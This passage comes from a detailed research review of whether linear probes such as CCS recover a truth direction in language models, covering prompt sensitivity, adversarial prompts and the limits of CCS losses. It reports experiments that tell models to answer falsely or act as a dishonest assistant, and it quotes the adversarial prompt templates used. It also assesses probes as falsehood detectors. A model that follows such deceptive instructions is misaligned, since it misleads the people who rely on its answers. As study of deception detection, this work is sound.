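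Question-answering training may also teach a model to respond to any question in its input. A model that infers from the wording what kind of answer to give, as UnifiedQA does, is more vulnerable to changes in wording, especially an added question meant to mislead it.

Another possible cause lies in the loss that fine-tuning minimises. It usually counts only the tokens of the response, and the prompt serves purely as input. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, suggest that this encourages models to memorise patterns in the responses. They gave the two kinds of token separate weights:

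loss = −(λₚ × sum of log p(prompt tokens) + λᵣ × sum of log p(response tokens)) / number of tokens with non-zero weight

Ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses, sets the prompt weight λₚ to 0 and the response weight λᵣ to 1. Chatterjee and colleagues tried 35 combinations of weights on five base models and three datasets, producing 525 fine-tuned models. Lower response weights consistently made the models less sensitive to changes in the prompt, which fits the suggested mechanism. Ordinary instruction tuning also made the prompts less probable to the model, but in most cases it hardly changed the probability of the responses. UnifiedQA's training also counted only the answers, but these were mostly a few words long, so the effect might be different there.

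Fine-tuning can also make answers depend less on prompt wording. A base model has learned to continue text of every kind, and nothing in that training marks "Answer:" as a request or makes its capitalisation irrelevant. A model fine-tuned on thousands of instructions and responses can learn which parts of a prompt define the task and which can be ignored. Whether this outweighs the harm from narrow formats depends on the data, so only a direct comparison of models before and after fine-tuning can show which effect is larger.

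### Base models and their tuned versions

The largest such comparison finds that tuned models are less sensitive to the prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. Their five prompt templates differ only in details such as "Answers:" versus "ANSWERS:" and "A." versus "A)". They measured how much changing the template alters the effect that combinations of words have on the model's output, rather than the spread of accuracy.

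To find these effects, they mask words in the question and options and record

v = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer token. In the simplest case, the joint effect of two words is

I = v(both words) − v(first word only) − v(second word only) + v(neither word)

This is what the two words contribute together beyond their separate contributions. For every combination with a substantial effect under at least one of two templates, Qin and colleagues compare the rescaled effect I under one template with the effect I′ under the other:

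change = |I − I′| / (½ × (|I| + |I′|))

The sensitivity score is the average of these changes. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a relative change of 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594. Any such reversal of sign counts as a change of 2, the maximum.

Qin and colleagues compare the scores of 15 base models with those of their tuned versions, and the tuned version scores lower in 14 of the 15 pairs. Llama-3-8B falls from 1.655 to 1.473 and Qwen3-14B from 1.555 to 1.425. The exception is OLMoE, which rises slightly, from 1.711 to 1.723. Size can matter more than tuning, since the base version of Llama-2-70B scores 1.507, lower than the tuned versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Tuned models also kept their advantage when the researchers used open-ended tasks and paraphrased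 the prompts.

Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning, but many of the tuned models were also trained on preferences or rewards, and the comparison can't separate the two. A lower score also doesn't guarantee steadier accuracy. Scores tend to be lower for models that give the same answer under different templates, but the individual effects can change a great deal even when the answer doesn't. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the substantial effects were unstable when the answer stayed the same.

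Chatterjee and colleagues reached a different result with their own fine-tuned models. They measured sensitivity to spelling errors, rewordings and format changes that preserve a prompt's intent. Ordinary instruction tuning often left a model more sensitive than its base model, and did so for Llama-3-8B with all three training datasets. They also report that ordinary tuning was the least sensitive setting in only one of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The comparison with the base models matters more for claim (a) than this second result, which means little because ordinary tuning was compared with 34 other settings and would rarely rank first by chance.

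Llama-3-8B became less sensitive in one study and more sensitive in the other. The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also tested different tuned models. Qin and colleagues used Meta's own instruction-tuned version, which had extensive post-training, while Chatterjee and colleagues trained theirs on between 1,000 and 150,000 examples. A model may learn the style of the responses early in instruction tuning and only later learn to ignore irrelevant changes in the prompt. If so, more data should help, but neither study isolates the effect of the amount of training.

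### Training on a single wording

Because UnifiedQA's formats are narrow, it is useful to know what happens when fine-tuning uses only one wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested this on a search task in which the model labels a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" to a query. Choi trained each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs with one fixed instruction, then tested it with ten paraphrases of that instruction that did not appear in training. One training instruction was short, and another added a detailed definition of relevance.

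Choi used the margin between the two labels to rank 100 candidate passages for each query. Ranking quality was measured by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. The table shows the standard deviation of nDCG@10 across the ten paraphrases. Threshold offsets cannot cause this variation, because adding a constant to all the margins would leave the ranking unchanged.

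| Model | Before training | After training, short instruction | After training, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

In the two smaller Qwen models, training on a single wording cut the spread by 54% to 71%. It also improved the rankings on average, so the smaller spread did not come from uniformly worse rankings. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither change was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the two training instructions was (0.0103, 95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). The choice of training instruction can therefore affect robustness even when the task and the examples are the same. Choi found no such reliable difference in Gemma or Mistral.

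This is good evidence that training on a single format does not have to make a model brittle. It does not test UnifiedQA's training recipe, however, because all of Choi's models had already been instruction-tuned and may have learned to handle different wordings during that stage. Choi also tested the models on the task they had just been trained on, whereas most of the tasks in the 2022 comparison were new to UnifiedQA.

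In Choi's second experiment, the measured effect of fine-tuning depended on the scoring method. Qwen3-8B judged whether products matched a search, and Choi scored it both on the answers it wrote and by comparing the probabilities of the two labels. With written answers, the spread in accuracy rose after fine-tuning, from 0.0121 to 0.0141 with one training instruction and 0.0171 with another. With the probability comparison, it fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 with the first instruction and rose slightly to 0.0138 with the second. The model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time, so bad formatting doesn't explain the difference. A test that lets the model write freely, as Khashabi and colleagues did, could therefore give the opposite result from one that compares probabilities, as Burns and colleagues did.

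Claim (a) is probably false as a general statement about fine-tuning. Post-trained models are mostly less sensitive to wording than their base models by Qin and colleagues' measure, and further training on one wording made small models steadier in Choi's tests. Chatterjee and colleagues' results are a real exception, so some kinds of fine-tuning probably do raise sensitivity. UnifiedQA's fine-tuning may have been one of them, but the original comparison can't show this because T5's accuracy was too low.

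### How brittle are newer models?

A fine-tuned model that is less sensitive to prompt wording than its base model can still make large errors. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompts of widely used benchmarks without changing the correct answers. In checks by a language model and human annotators, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. The table shows results for four of the eight models in the main comparison. For each type of change, the researchers took the version that hurt accuracy most on each benchmark and averaged the loss, in percentage points, over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

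| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or newlines | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the question does little harm to three of these four models, while typos harm all of them. Llama 3.1-8B loses more than a fifth of its answers when the prompt includes padding that a human reader would hardly notice. The paraphrases may be unusually easy, because GPT-4o wrote them and may have turned awkward questions into more standard English. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about the 2022 spreads, which mix changes in wording and layout. UnifiedQA's 9.6-point spread could come largely from layout.

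Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy overall but made answers only slightly less sensitive to wording. On a set of word-level changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop in accuracy from 2.79 points to 2.38.

Romanou and colleagues also measure brittleness in a way that avoids the floor effect in the T5 comparison. They mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then split the variance of these marks into two parts:

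total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across prompts

A question adds nothing to the second part if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right with half of the prompts. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. It is roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the score may include some random variation in the outputs.

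This score can detect changes that the spread of accuracy misses. If a model gets 80% right with each of two prompts but fails on different questions, the spread is 0, although up to 40% of its answers have switched between right and wrong. A model that makes a new guess for every prompt would also have a small spread, but nearly all of its variance would be within questions. A model as close to chance as T5 could therefore look steady by the 2022 measure and very brittle by this one.

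## What happened when UnifiedQA was prompted towards wrong answers?

Properly testing claim (c), that the truth direction still separates true from false when the model's answers fail, requires prompts that make most of the answers wrong. Ordinary rewording is too mild to do this. Researchers tried to do it with UnifiedQA in 2022 and again in 2023, but only the 2023 attempt pushed the model's accuracy below chance.

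### Absurd answers before the question

Burns and colleagues prefixed each prompt with seven questions and absurd answers. For example, the answers gave life expectancy in the United States as 10 years, the location of the 1992 Olympics as the moon, and the square root of banana as 42. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate text might continue a run of false answers with another, even if its hidden states still distinguished true from false. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, without and with the prefix.

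| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 89.8 → 90.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 | 90.5 → 90.3 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 86.1 → 86.3 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 78.1 → 79.1 |

Only UnifiedQA's answers got much worse. The small rise in its CCS accuracy may be noise, since the standard error of these averages could be as high as 0.8 points, but the 9.5-point drop in the accuracy of its answers is far too large to be noise. A threshold offset can't explain the drop, because calibration removes any such offset.

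UnifiedQA and T5 each lost slightly less than a third of their lead over chance. UnifiedQA lost 9.5 of 30.4 points, and T5 lost 2.8 of 8.8. UnifiedQA's larger drop in points therefore doesn't necessarily mean that question-answering fine-tuning made it more vulnerable.

It is also doubtful that the false answers caused the drop in accuracy. Burns and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they used correct answers in the prefix instead. They suggest that the prefix may have reduced accuracy because it was unlike the model's training data.

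Burns and colleagues also looked at the tokens that UnifiedQA rated most likely on film reviews. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With it, most of the top tokens had nothing to do with sentiment, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text, but it seems more likely that the prefix confused the model about the task. Zero-shot accuracy compares only the two permitted answers, so it doesn't show when the model rates a number as more likely than either. Accuracy also moved towards 50%, as confusion would predict, whereas consistent imitation of false answers would have pushed it below 50%.

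Burns and colleagues ran this test in the same setting as their main experiments, so they probably trained the CCS probe on prompts with the prefix. If so, the probe's 83.8% accuracy doesn't show that a direction found on ordinary prompts still worked when the prefix was added.

### Encoder and decoder

The robustness was confined to UnifiedQA's encoder. On decoder states, CCS lost 7.5 points, almost as much as the answers did.

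One possible explanation is that the encoder identifies the right answer and the prefix disrupts a later step. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gives this some support. It gave language models solved examples with either correct or incorrect answers and decoded predictions from intermediate layers. The two kinds of example had similar effects in early layers, but after a "critical layer", accuracy with the incorrect examples fell progressively. Disabling certain late attention heads that copied false information from the examples reduced this drop.

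However, the two probes also used different inputs. According to the appendix by Burns and colleagues, the decoder probe uses a run in which the encoder receives only the question, as it does when the model scores its own options. The encoder probe, which stayed accurate, uses the separate run described earlier, in which the encoder also receives a proposed answer and UnifiedQA doesn't choose one.

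The task may be easier for the encoder in that run, because it can compare the question directly with a proposed answer. The 2022 results can't separate this advantage from the effect of reading an earlier stage of the model. Running CCS without the proposed answers wouldn't help, because the encoder would receive identical inputs for both halves of a contrast pair. Researchers could instead train a supervised probe on the encoder's states for the question alone to predict which option is right. If the probe stayed accurate when the model's answers were wrong, that would be better evidence that the model had the information when it answered.

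### Four adversarial prompts

Nandi, i and colleagues (2023) found the larger drop in *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting*, a project of the AI Safety Hub Labs research programme published on the forum LessWrong. They tried four additions to the original prompts on the same models as Burns and colleagues, except T0, which they excluded because of its overlapping training data. They also left GPT-J out of their analysis because its initial accuracy was only 52.4%.

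| Name | Full prompt | Models whose answers it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Suffix | `<Original prompt> What is the incorrect answer?` | UnifiedQA, RoBERTa, DeBERTa |
| Ask Prefix | `What is the incorrect answer? <Original prompt>` | UnifiedQA, T5 |
| Incorrect Prefix | `One of the following choices is "<incorrect answer>" <Original prompt>` | All four |
| Correct Prefix | `One of the following choices is "<correct answer>" <Original prompt>` | All four |

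Nandi and colleagues trained their probes on clean prompts and tested them on the altered ones, which makes this a better test of claim (c). They used CCS, supervised logistic regression and, as a baseline, 100 random probes.

Choosing the sign of the CCS direction again for each altered prompt would have hidden any reversal. But the reported CCS accuracy is below 31% in one case, so the sign must have been kept from the clean prompts.

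In the most extreme case, evidently Ask Prefix, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, while CCS went from 81% to 80%. This was also the most favourable case for CCS. Across the three prompts that push towards wrong answers, UnifiedQA was at most 55% accurate and CCS at least 67%. Since 67% is 14 points below CCS's clean score, the truth direction may have lost a good deal of accuracy on at least one of the prompts.

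Each of the four models, including UnifiedQA, had at least one prompt that brought its accuracy below 50% and reduced it by more than 25 points. If T5 started near the 58.8% that Burns and colleagues measured, its accuracy must have fallen below 34%. This kind of failure therefore doesn't require question-answering fine-tuning, although T5's pretraining had included some questions with answer keys.

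DeBERTa is the clearest counterexample to claim (c). With Incorrect Prefix, the accuracy of every method, including the supervised probe, fell below 31%. The directions that had separated right from wrong answers on clean prompts now mostly ranked the wrong answer higher. More generally, Nandi and colleagues found that when a prompt made a model's answers less accurate, it usually lowered the probes' accuracy too, but by less. The supervised probes lost less accuracy than CCS.

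CCS was most stable in T5 and UnifiedQA. Nandi and colleagues suggest that T5 may have learned a more salient truth direction than the other models. UnifiedQA could have inherited it, which would fit claim (d). But these were also the only two models in the study with both an encoder and a decoder, which could explain the stability instead. DeBERTa answers by judging a question paired with a proposed answer, so its answer and the probe depend on much the same computation, and it isn't surprising that they fail together. In UnifiedQA, the answer and the probe's result come from separate runs. Separating the two explanations would require an encoder-decoder model that doesn't descend from T5.

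### Disagreement as a falsehood detector

Nandi and colleagues propose using CCS as a falsehood detector for UnifiedQA, treating the model's answer as suspect when the probe disagrees with it. The two disagreed on 24% of clean questions and on 70% of questions with Ask Prefix. Each question has only two options, so whenever CCS and UnifiedQA disagree, exactly one of them is right. With Ask Prefix, CCS was right in 86% of the disagreements. This figure and CCS's overall accuracy of 80% give the following breakdown of all the questions.

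| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS right | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| CCS wrong | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The implied accuracy of the answers is about 30%, close to the reported 27%. A small mismatch is expected because Nandi and colleagues calculated each figure separately for each dataset and then averaged the results.

When CCS disagreed with UnifiedQA's answers on clean prompts, it was right only 51% of the time. The overall accuracies imply an even lower figure of 42%, because CCS was four percentage points less accurate than the answers and the two disagreed on 24% of questions, so CCS should have been right on about 10 of every 24 disagreements. Either way, a disagreement on a clean prompt gives little reason to prefer the probe's prediction.

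The rise from 51% to 86% was at least partly because there were many more wrong answers to find. About 15% of answers were wrong on clean prompts and about 70% with Ask Prefix, where flagging answers at random would therefore have been right 70% of the time. The detector caught about 86% of the wrong answers with Ask Prefix, compared with between 67% and 82% on clean prompts, but it also flagged about a third of the right answers, up from about 15%. It was therefore not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its flags were only trustworthy if one already knew that most of the answers were wrong.

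### Was UnifiedQA failing or obeying?

When a prompt asks for the incorrect answer and the model gives it, the 2023 study scores that answer as an error. A model that could answer every question correctly, but always followed such prompts, would therefore score 0% on them.

UnifiedQA gets 85% right on clean prompts, so if it reversed every answer it would score 15%. Its actual score of 27% is what one would get if it reversed 83% of its answers:

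0.83 × 15% + 0.17 × 85% ≈ 27%

Reversing UnifiedQA's answers gives 73% accuracy, which is only 12 points below its accuracy on clean prompts, so the answers lost much less information than the 58-point drop suggests. CCS does only seven points better than the reversed answers. That gap may be even smaller, because 27% is an average over ten datasets. If the prompt made UnifiedQA answer mostly wrongly on some datasets but not on others, reversing only the answers on the first group would give more than 73%.

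Other explanations fit the figures less well. Confusion would have brought accuracy towards 50%, and calibration would have removed a general preference for one answer, such as "no" or "negative". Accuracy can fall well below 50% on balanced, calibrated data only if the model's preference depends on which answer is right for each question.

UnifiedQA was trained on some questions whose correct answer is a false statement. Its training data included RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese students. *Dynamic Fusion Networks for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017) gives an example from RACE that begins "The following is true EXCEPT".

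Still, models at the time did not usually follow prompts asking for wrong answers. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) tested GPT-3, OPT, InstructGPT and T0 on nine datasets with pairs of prompts, one asking for a correct or appropriate answer and the other for an incorrect or inappropriate one. Nearly all of the models and methods averaged about 50% accuracy across the two kinds of prompt, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to both. Larger models did worse when asked for the wrong answer. Three 13-year-olds who took some of the same tests beat the best method by 31.3 points.

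The position of the request may explain why UnifiedQA was different. Ask Prefix puts "What is the incorrect answer?" at the start of the input, where the question appeared in the format Khashabi and colleagues used to fine-tune UnifiedQA. Position could also explain why T5 was the only other model that Ask Prefix affected, since its supervised tasks began with a short text identifying the task. If so, UnifiedQA learned from fine-tuning which part of the input to treat as the question, and putting a different question there was enough to change how it answered.

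The prompts that mention an answer don't request anything. "One of the following choices is" followed by a quoted option is a true statement about the list of choices. The right response hasn't changed, so a model that switches to a quoted wrong option has made a real mistake. A model that always copied the quoted option would score 0% with Incorrect Prefix and 100% with Correct Prefix without evaluating either answer. Reversing its answers would then recover only the information the experimenters had put into the prompts, because they needed the answer key to write them.

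Nandi and colleagues compare this to earlier attacks on reading-comprehension systems, in which putting a wrong answer in a familiar-looking context made the model more likely to give that answer. UnifiedQA may be especially prone to such errors because much of its training consisted of copying phrases from passages.

### Why did the probe keep working?

Nandi and colleagues suggest that the probe picks out the part of the hidden representation that most resembles its training data, so the added text affects the model's output but not the probe's.

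A linear probe cannot ignore particular words, because it receives only one vector per text. It stays accurate when the prompt is altered only if the vectors for right and wrong answers keep the same order along the probe's direction. In UnifiedQA's encoder, they mostly did with Ask Prefix. Normalisation may have helped, if the researchers used the altered prompts' own means.

With Ask Prefix, the completed text opens with "What is the incorrect answer?", continues with, for example, a favourable film review, and ends with "positive". That is the right sentiment but the wrong reply to the opening question. If the probe had tracked whether the reply satisfied the whole prompt, its accuracy would have dropped to around 20%. It stayed at 80%, so the probe tracked whether the proposed answer fitted the original question, without the prefix.

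This supports claim (c) for UnifiedQA, because the probe could have followed the requested answer but didn't. However, the encoder may have made little use of the opening question in the probe's run, where an answer was present and the decoder had nothing to produce. All four additions also leave the original prompt intact. Nandi and colleagues call for tests that change its structure more radically.

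### Newer models asked for wrong answers

Some newer models obey such requests much more consistently than UnifiedQA did. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to label statements "True" or "False". In the neutral prompt, they simply requested an assessment, while in the deceptive one they described the model as a dishonest assistant and told it to assess the statement incorrectly. The table shows accuracy in percent on simple affirmative statements.

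| Model | Neutral prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0 | 92.2 |

The table doesn't support Long and colleagues' claim that all of the models readily follow deceptive instructions. Mistral-7B mostly kept giving correct labels. Gemma-2-2B also scored almost exactly 50% on several other datasets, which suggests that it gave nearly every statement the same label. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest accuracy of the seven models under the deceptive prompt, but its answers are the most informative, since reversing them gives almost 90% accuracy.

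Probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B could predict the instructed label under every type of prompt. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal is preserved and that later layers change the answer. But they trained new probes for each type of prompt, so they could have missed a truth direction that reversed under the deceptive prompt.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result to the one for UnifiedQA. They told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and added two sample questions with false answers. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. They had trained a logistic regression probe on questions without this prompt, using the hidden state at a proposed "Yes" or "No". When they applied the probe after the opposite-day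 exchange, without retraining it, it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The same reversal appeared in Qwen3 14B, though the results were noisier.

Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe had found something closer to the behaviour the model treats as correct. Without the opposite-day prompt, that behaviour is to give the true answer, so it can't be distinguished from truth. When they included opposite-day prompts in the training data, they could fit a direction that was consistent with and without the prompt. The hidden states therefore still contained information about truth, but the original probe no longer decoded it correctly.

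Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, analyses this ambiguity with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either. With rivals they are always opposite, so for any one probe:

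AUC for the required answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using system prompts with different wordings. On one prompt, two probes each classified every held-out ally case correctly. On the rival cases, the probe trained on that prompt had an AUC of 0.080 for the truth, while a fixed probe trained on a reference prompt had an AUC of 0.986. Across 14 prompts, the retrained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 and the fixed probe from 0.875 to 1.000. Since the secret value appears in the prompt, the fixed probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. Still, the comparison shows that perfect accuracy on clean cases doesn't determine how a probe will behave when the model answers falsely. A different probe for UnifiedQA with the same clean accuracy might also have ranked false answers above true ones.

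A probe's output can follow the model's answer even when the prompt doesn't ask for a false one. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first turn of dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B and applied it again, without retraining, after the user had replied. The probe's output changed with the answer the model kept.

The input format can't fully explain why UnifiedQA's probe was so robust, because Gemma 3's probe was also applied to texts that already contained a proposed answer, and it still reversed. The opposite-day prompt was stronger, with two false answers as examples, and Gemma 3 was trained extensively to follow users' requests. Its hidden states may therefore reflect what the user has asked for even when it is processing an answer supplied by someone else.

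## Do the probes detect truth or something that accompanies it?

A probe's accuracy measures how often its output agrees with the answer key. The right answer is usually also the more plausible one and the one most people would give, so a probe could score well by tracking plausibility or popularity instead of truth. Claims (b) and (c) require a direction that tracks truth even when the right answer is less plausible or less popular than a wrong one.

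### Evidence from transfer

Burns and colleagues' main evidence that CCS finds something general is that it transfers between tasks. They trained CCS on each of their ten datasets and tested it on each of the others. In most cases, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the test dataset itself. There is no reason to expect this of a probe that had only learned, for example, which label tends to be right in a set of film reviews, if it were tested on yes/no questions about a passage. Training on film reviews also gave much the same accuracy as training on topic classification, which suggests that CCS finds similar directions on different datasets.

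However, all ten datasets pair a question with a proposed answer, so a direction that tracked how well the answer fits the question would transfer just as well as one that tracked truth.

Marks and Tegmark avoided this format by using plain statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Each dataset has one template and one topic, and some datasets repeat the statements of another with "not" inserted, which makes it possible to separate truth from plausibility. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is 0.85 for the statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish vocabulary. For the versions with "not", the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false.

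Marks and Tegmark trained control probes on non-factual text with probable or improbable final words. These probes did well on Spanish vocabulary, where probable statements are mostly true, but worse than chance on some datasets where probability and truth conflict. Truth probes generalised better, so they must depend on something besides the probability of the text.

The wording of the statements could also reveal whether they are true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with a classifier that predicts truth from short sequences of words alone, without a language model, and scores close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. When trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", this classifier gets 0% right, compared with 7% for the published probe on LLaMA-2-13B and 55% for the one on LLaMA-2-70B. The paper concludes that the probes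 transfer substantially better than wording does. That is generous, since guessing would score 50%. At 7%, the LLaMA-2-13B probe labels almost every statement the wrong way round, as it would if it had learned whether the first number is larger.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent narrower properties, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China", while larger models represent something more general. Training probes on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements helps, because whether the first number is larger then no longer predicts truth. But all their statements are simple and uncontroversial, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed".

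### Evidence from interventions

Marks and Tegmark used statements about Spanish vocabulary to test whether a direction influences the model's judgments as well as predicting truth. They added the direction to the hidden states of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. The table shows the effects for the difference-of-means direction, where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete switch.

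| Data used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

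A direction derived from number comparisons can make the 70-billion-parameter model reject correct Spanish translations. This is good evidence that the model uses something shared between the two topics when it judges statements.

The last row makes it less certain that the shared property is truth, because text probability also has a large effect in three of the four columns and almost coincides with truth on these Spanish statements. Repeating the interventions on the negated translations, where probability and truth are negatively correlated, would separate the two better. The fourth row is also puzzling, because adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary but reduced the effect in the smaller model from 0.71 to 0.26.

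A base model could plausibly learn to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so representing whether one statement is true helps the model predict the next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true from false along a linear direction. Ravfogel and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in pretrained language models.

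This mechanism makes it more credible that UnifiedQA inherited its truth direction from its base model (claim (d)), since web text probably has some of the same structure. It also suggests that a model may learn to represent something closer to "this text comes from a reliable source" than to truth.

### Random probes and many directions

High accuracy is less impressive if a random direction achieves it too. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested randomly initialized CCS probes without training them. On some easy datasets, they averaged 75% accuracy. The experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J and covered only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%.

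Choosing each probe's sign with the test labels adds only about two points to pure guessing, so most of the lead over 50% must come from the hidden states. For each question, take the difference z⁺ − z⁻ between the two normalised states. These differences form two groups, one for questions where "yes" is right and one for questions where "no" is right. Let D be the distance from each group's centre to the midpoint between them, and V the total variance within the groups. If that variance is normally distributed and spread over many directions, then

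average accuracy of a random probe ≈ ½ + arctan(D / √V) / π

An average of 75% requires D² = V, which means the right answer accounts for about half of all the variation in the differences. On such a dataset, almost any direction captures some of the separation.

The random baseline shows that right and wrong answers are very far apart in the hidden states. That supports the existence of some strong feature related to correctness, but it makes CCS's results less impressive, because finding a decent direction in such data is not difficult. Burns pointed out in a reply under the post that an improvement from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

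Roger also found that CCS does not pick out a unique direction. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly over the sequence, and least in UnifiedQA. When he trained the probes on all the datasets together, the first was 92% accurate and the second 91%.

These results don't show that UnifiedQA represents 20 different truth-like properties. Suppose, for example, that every right answer has a hidden state of (1, 1, …, 1) and every wrong answer has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each entry alone classifies the answers perfectly, and the entries' directions are all at right angles to one another, even though the two groups differ in only one way.

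Burns similarly replied that when two groups of points are well separated in a high-dimensional space, many different boundaries will divide them. Roger's accuracy figures don't show whether the 20 probes ever make different predictions, which is what matters here. Two probes may agree on ordinary prompts but disagree on altered ones, as Jayabahu found with two probes that were both perfect on honest cases. The result is therefore a stronger objection to claim (c) than to claim (b). It doesn't settle whether the truth direction exists, but it means that a study using a different direction with the same clean accuracy might have found a less robust probe.

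Principal component analysis on the contrast pairs reaches 78.8% in UnifiedQA and 68.3% in T5, compared with 82.1% and 71.5% for CCS, so most of the performance must come from the pairs themselves. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and passage, so subtracting one state from the other cancels much of the variation in topic and style. The subtraction leaves whatever distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one, which makes the direction easy to find, but this includes plausibility and fit with the question as well as truth.

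### Why the CCS losses cannot identify truth

CCS was supposed to have an advantage over simpler methods because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and few features other than truth follow this rule. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the rule does not distinguish truth from other features.

Take any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and define a probe by

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

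The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. The probe's answer to each question is

½ × (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)) = ½ × (h + h) = h

A perfect loss is therefore compatible with any pattern of answers whatsoever.

For example, suppose an experimenter picks "Shed" or "Banana" at random for each pair of texts about a film review and adds that word after the answer in both texts. The table compares the outputs (p⁺, p⁻) of a probe that tracks the review with those of a probe that tracks the word. Here p⁺ is the output for the text with the answer "positive".

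| Review | Added word | Review probe | Word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Shed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Favourable | Banana | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unfavourable | Shed | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Unfavourable | Banana | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both probes have a loss of 0 on every row. The review probe gets all four questions right, while the word probe gets two.

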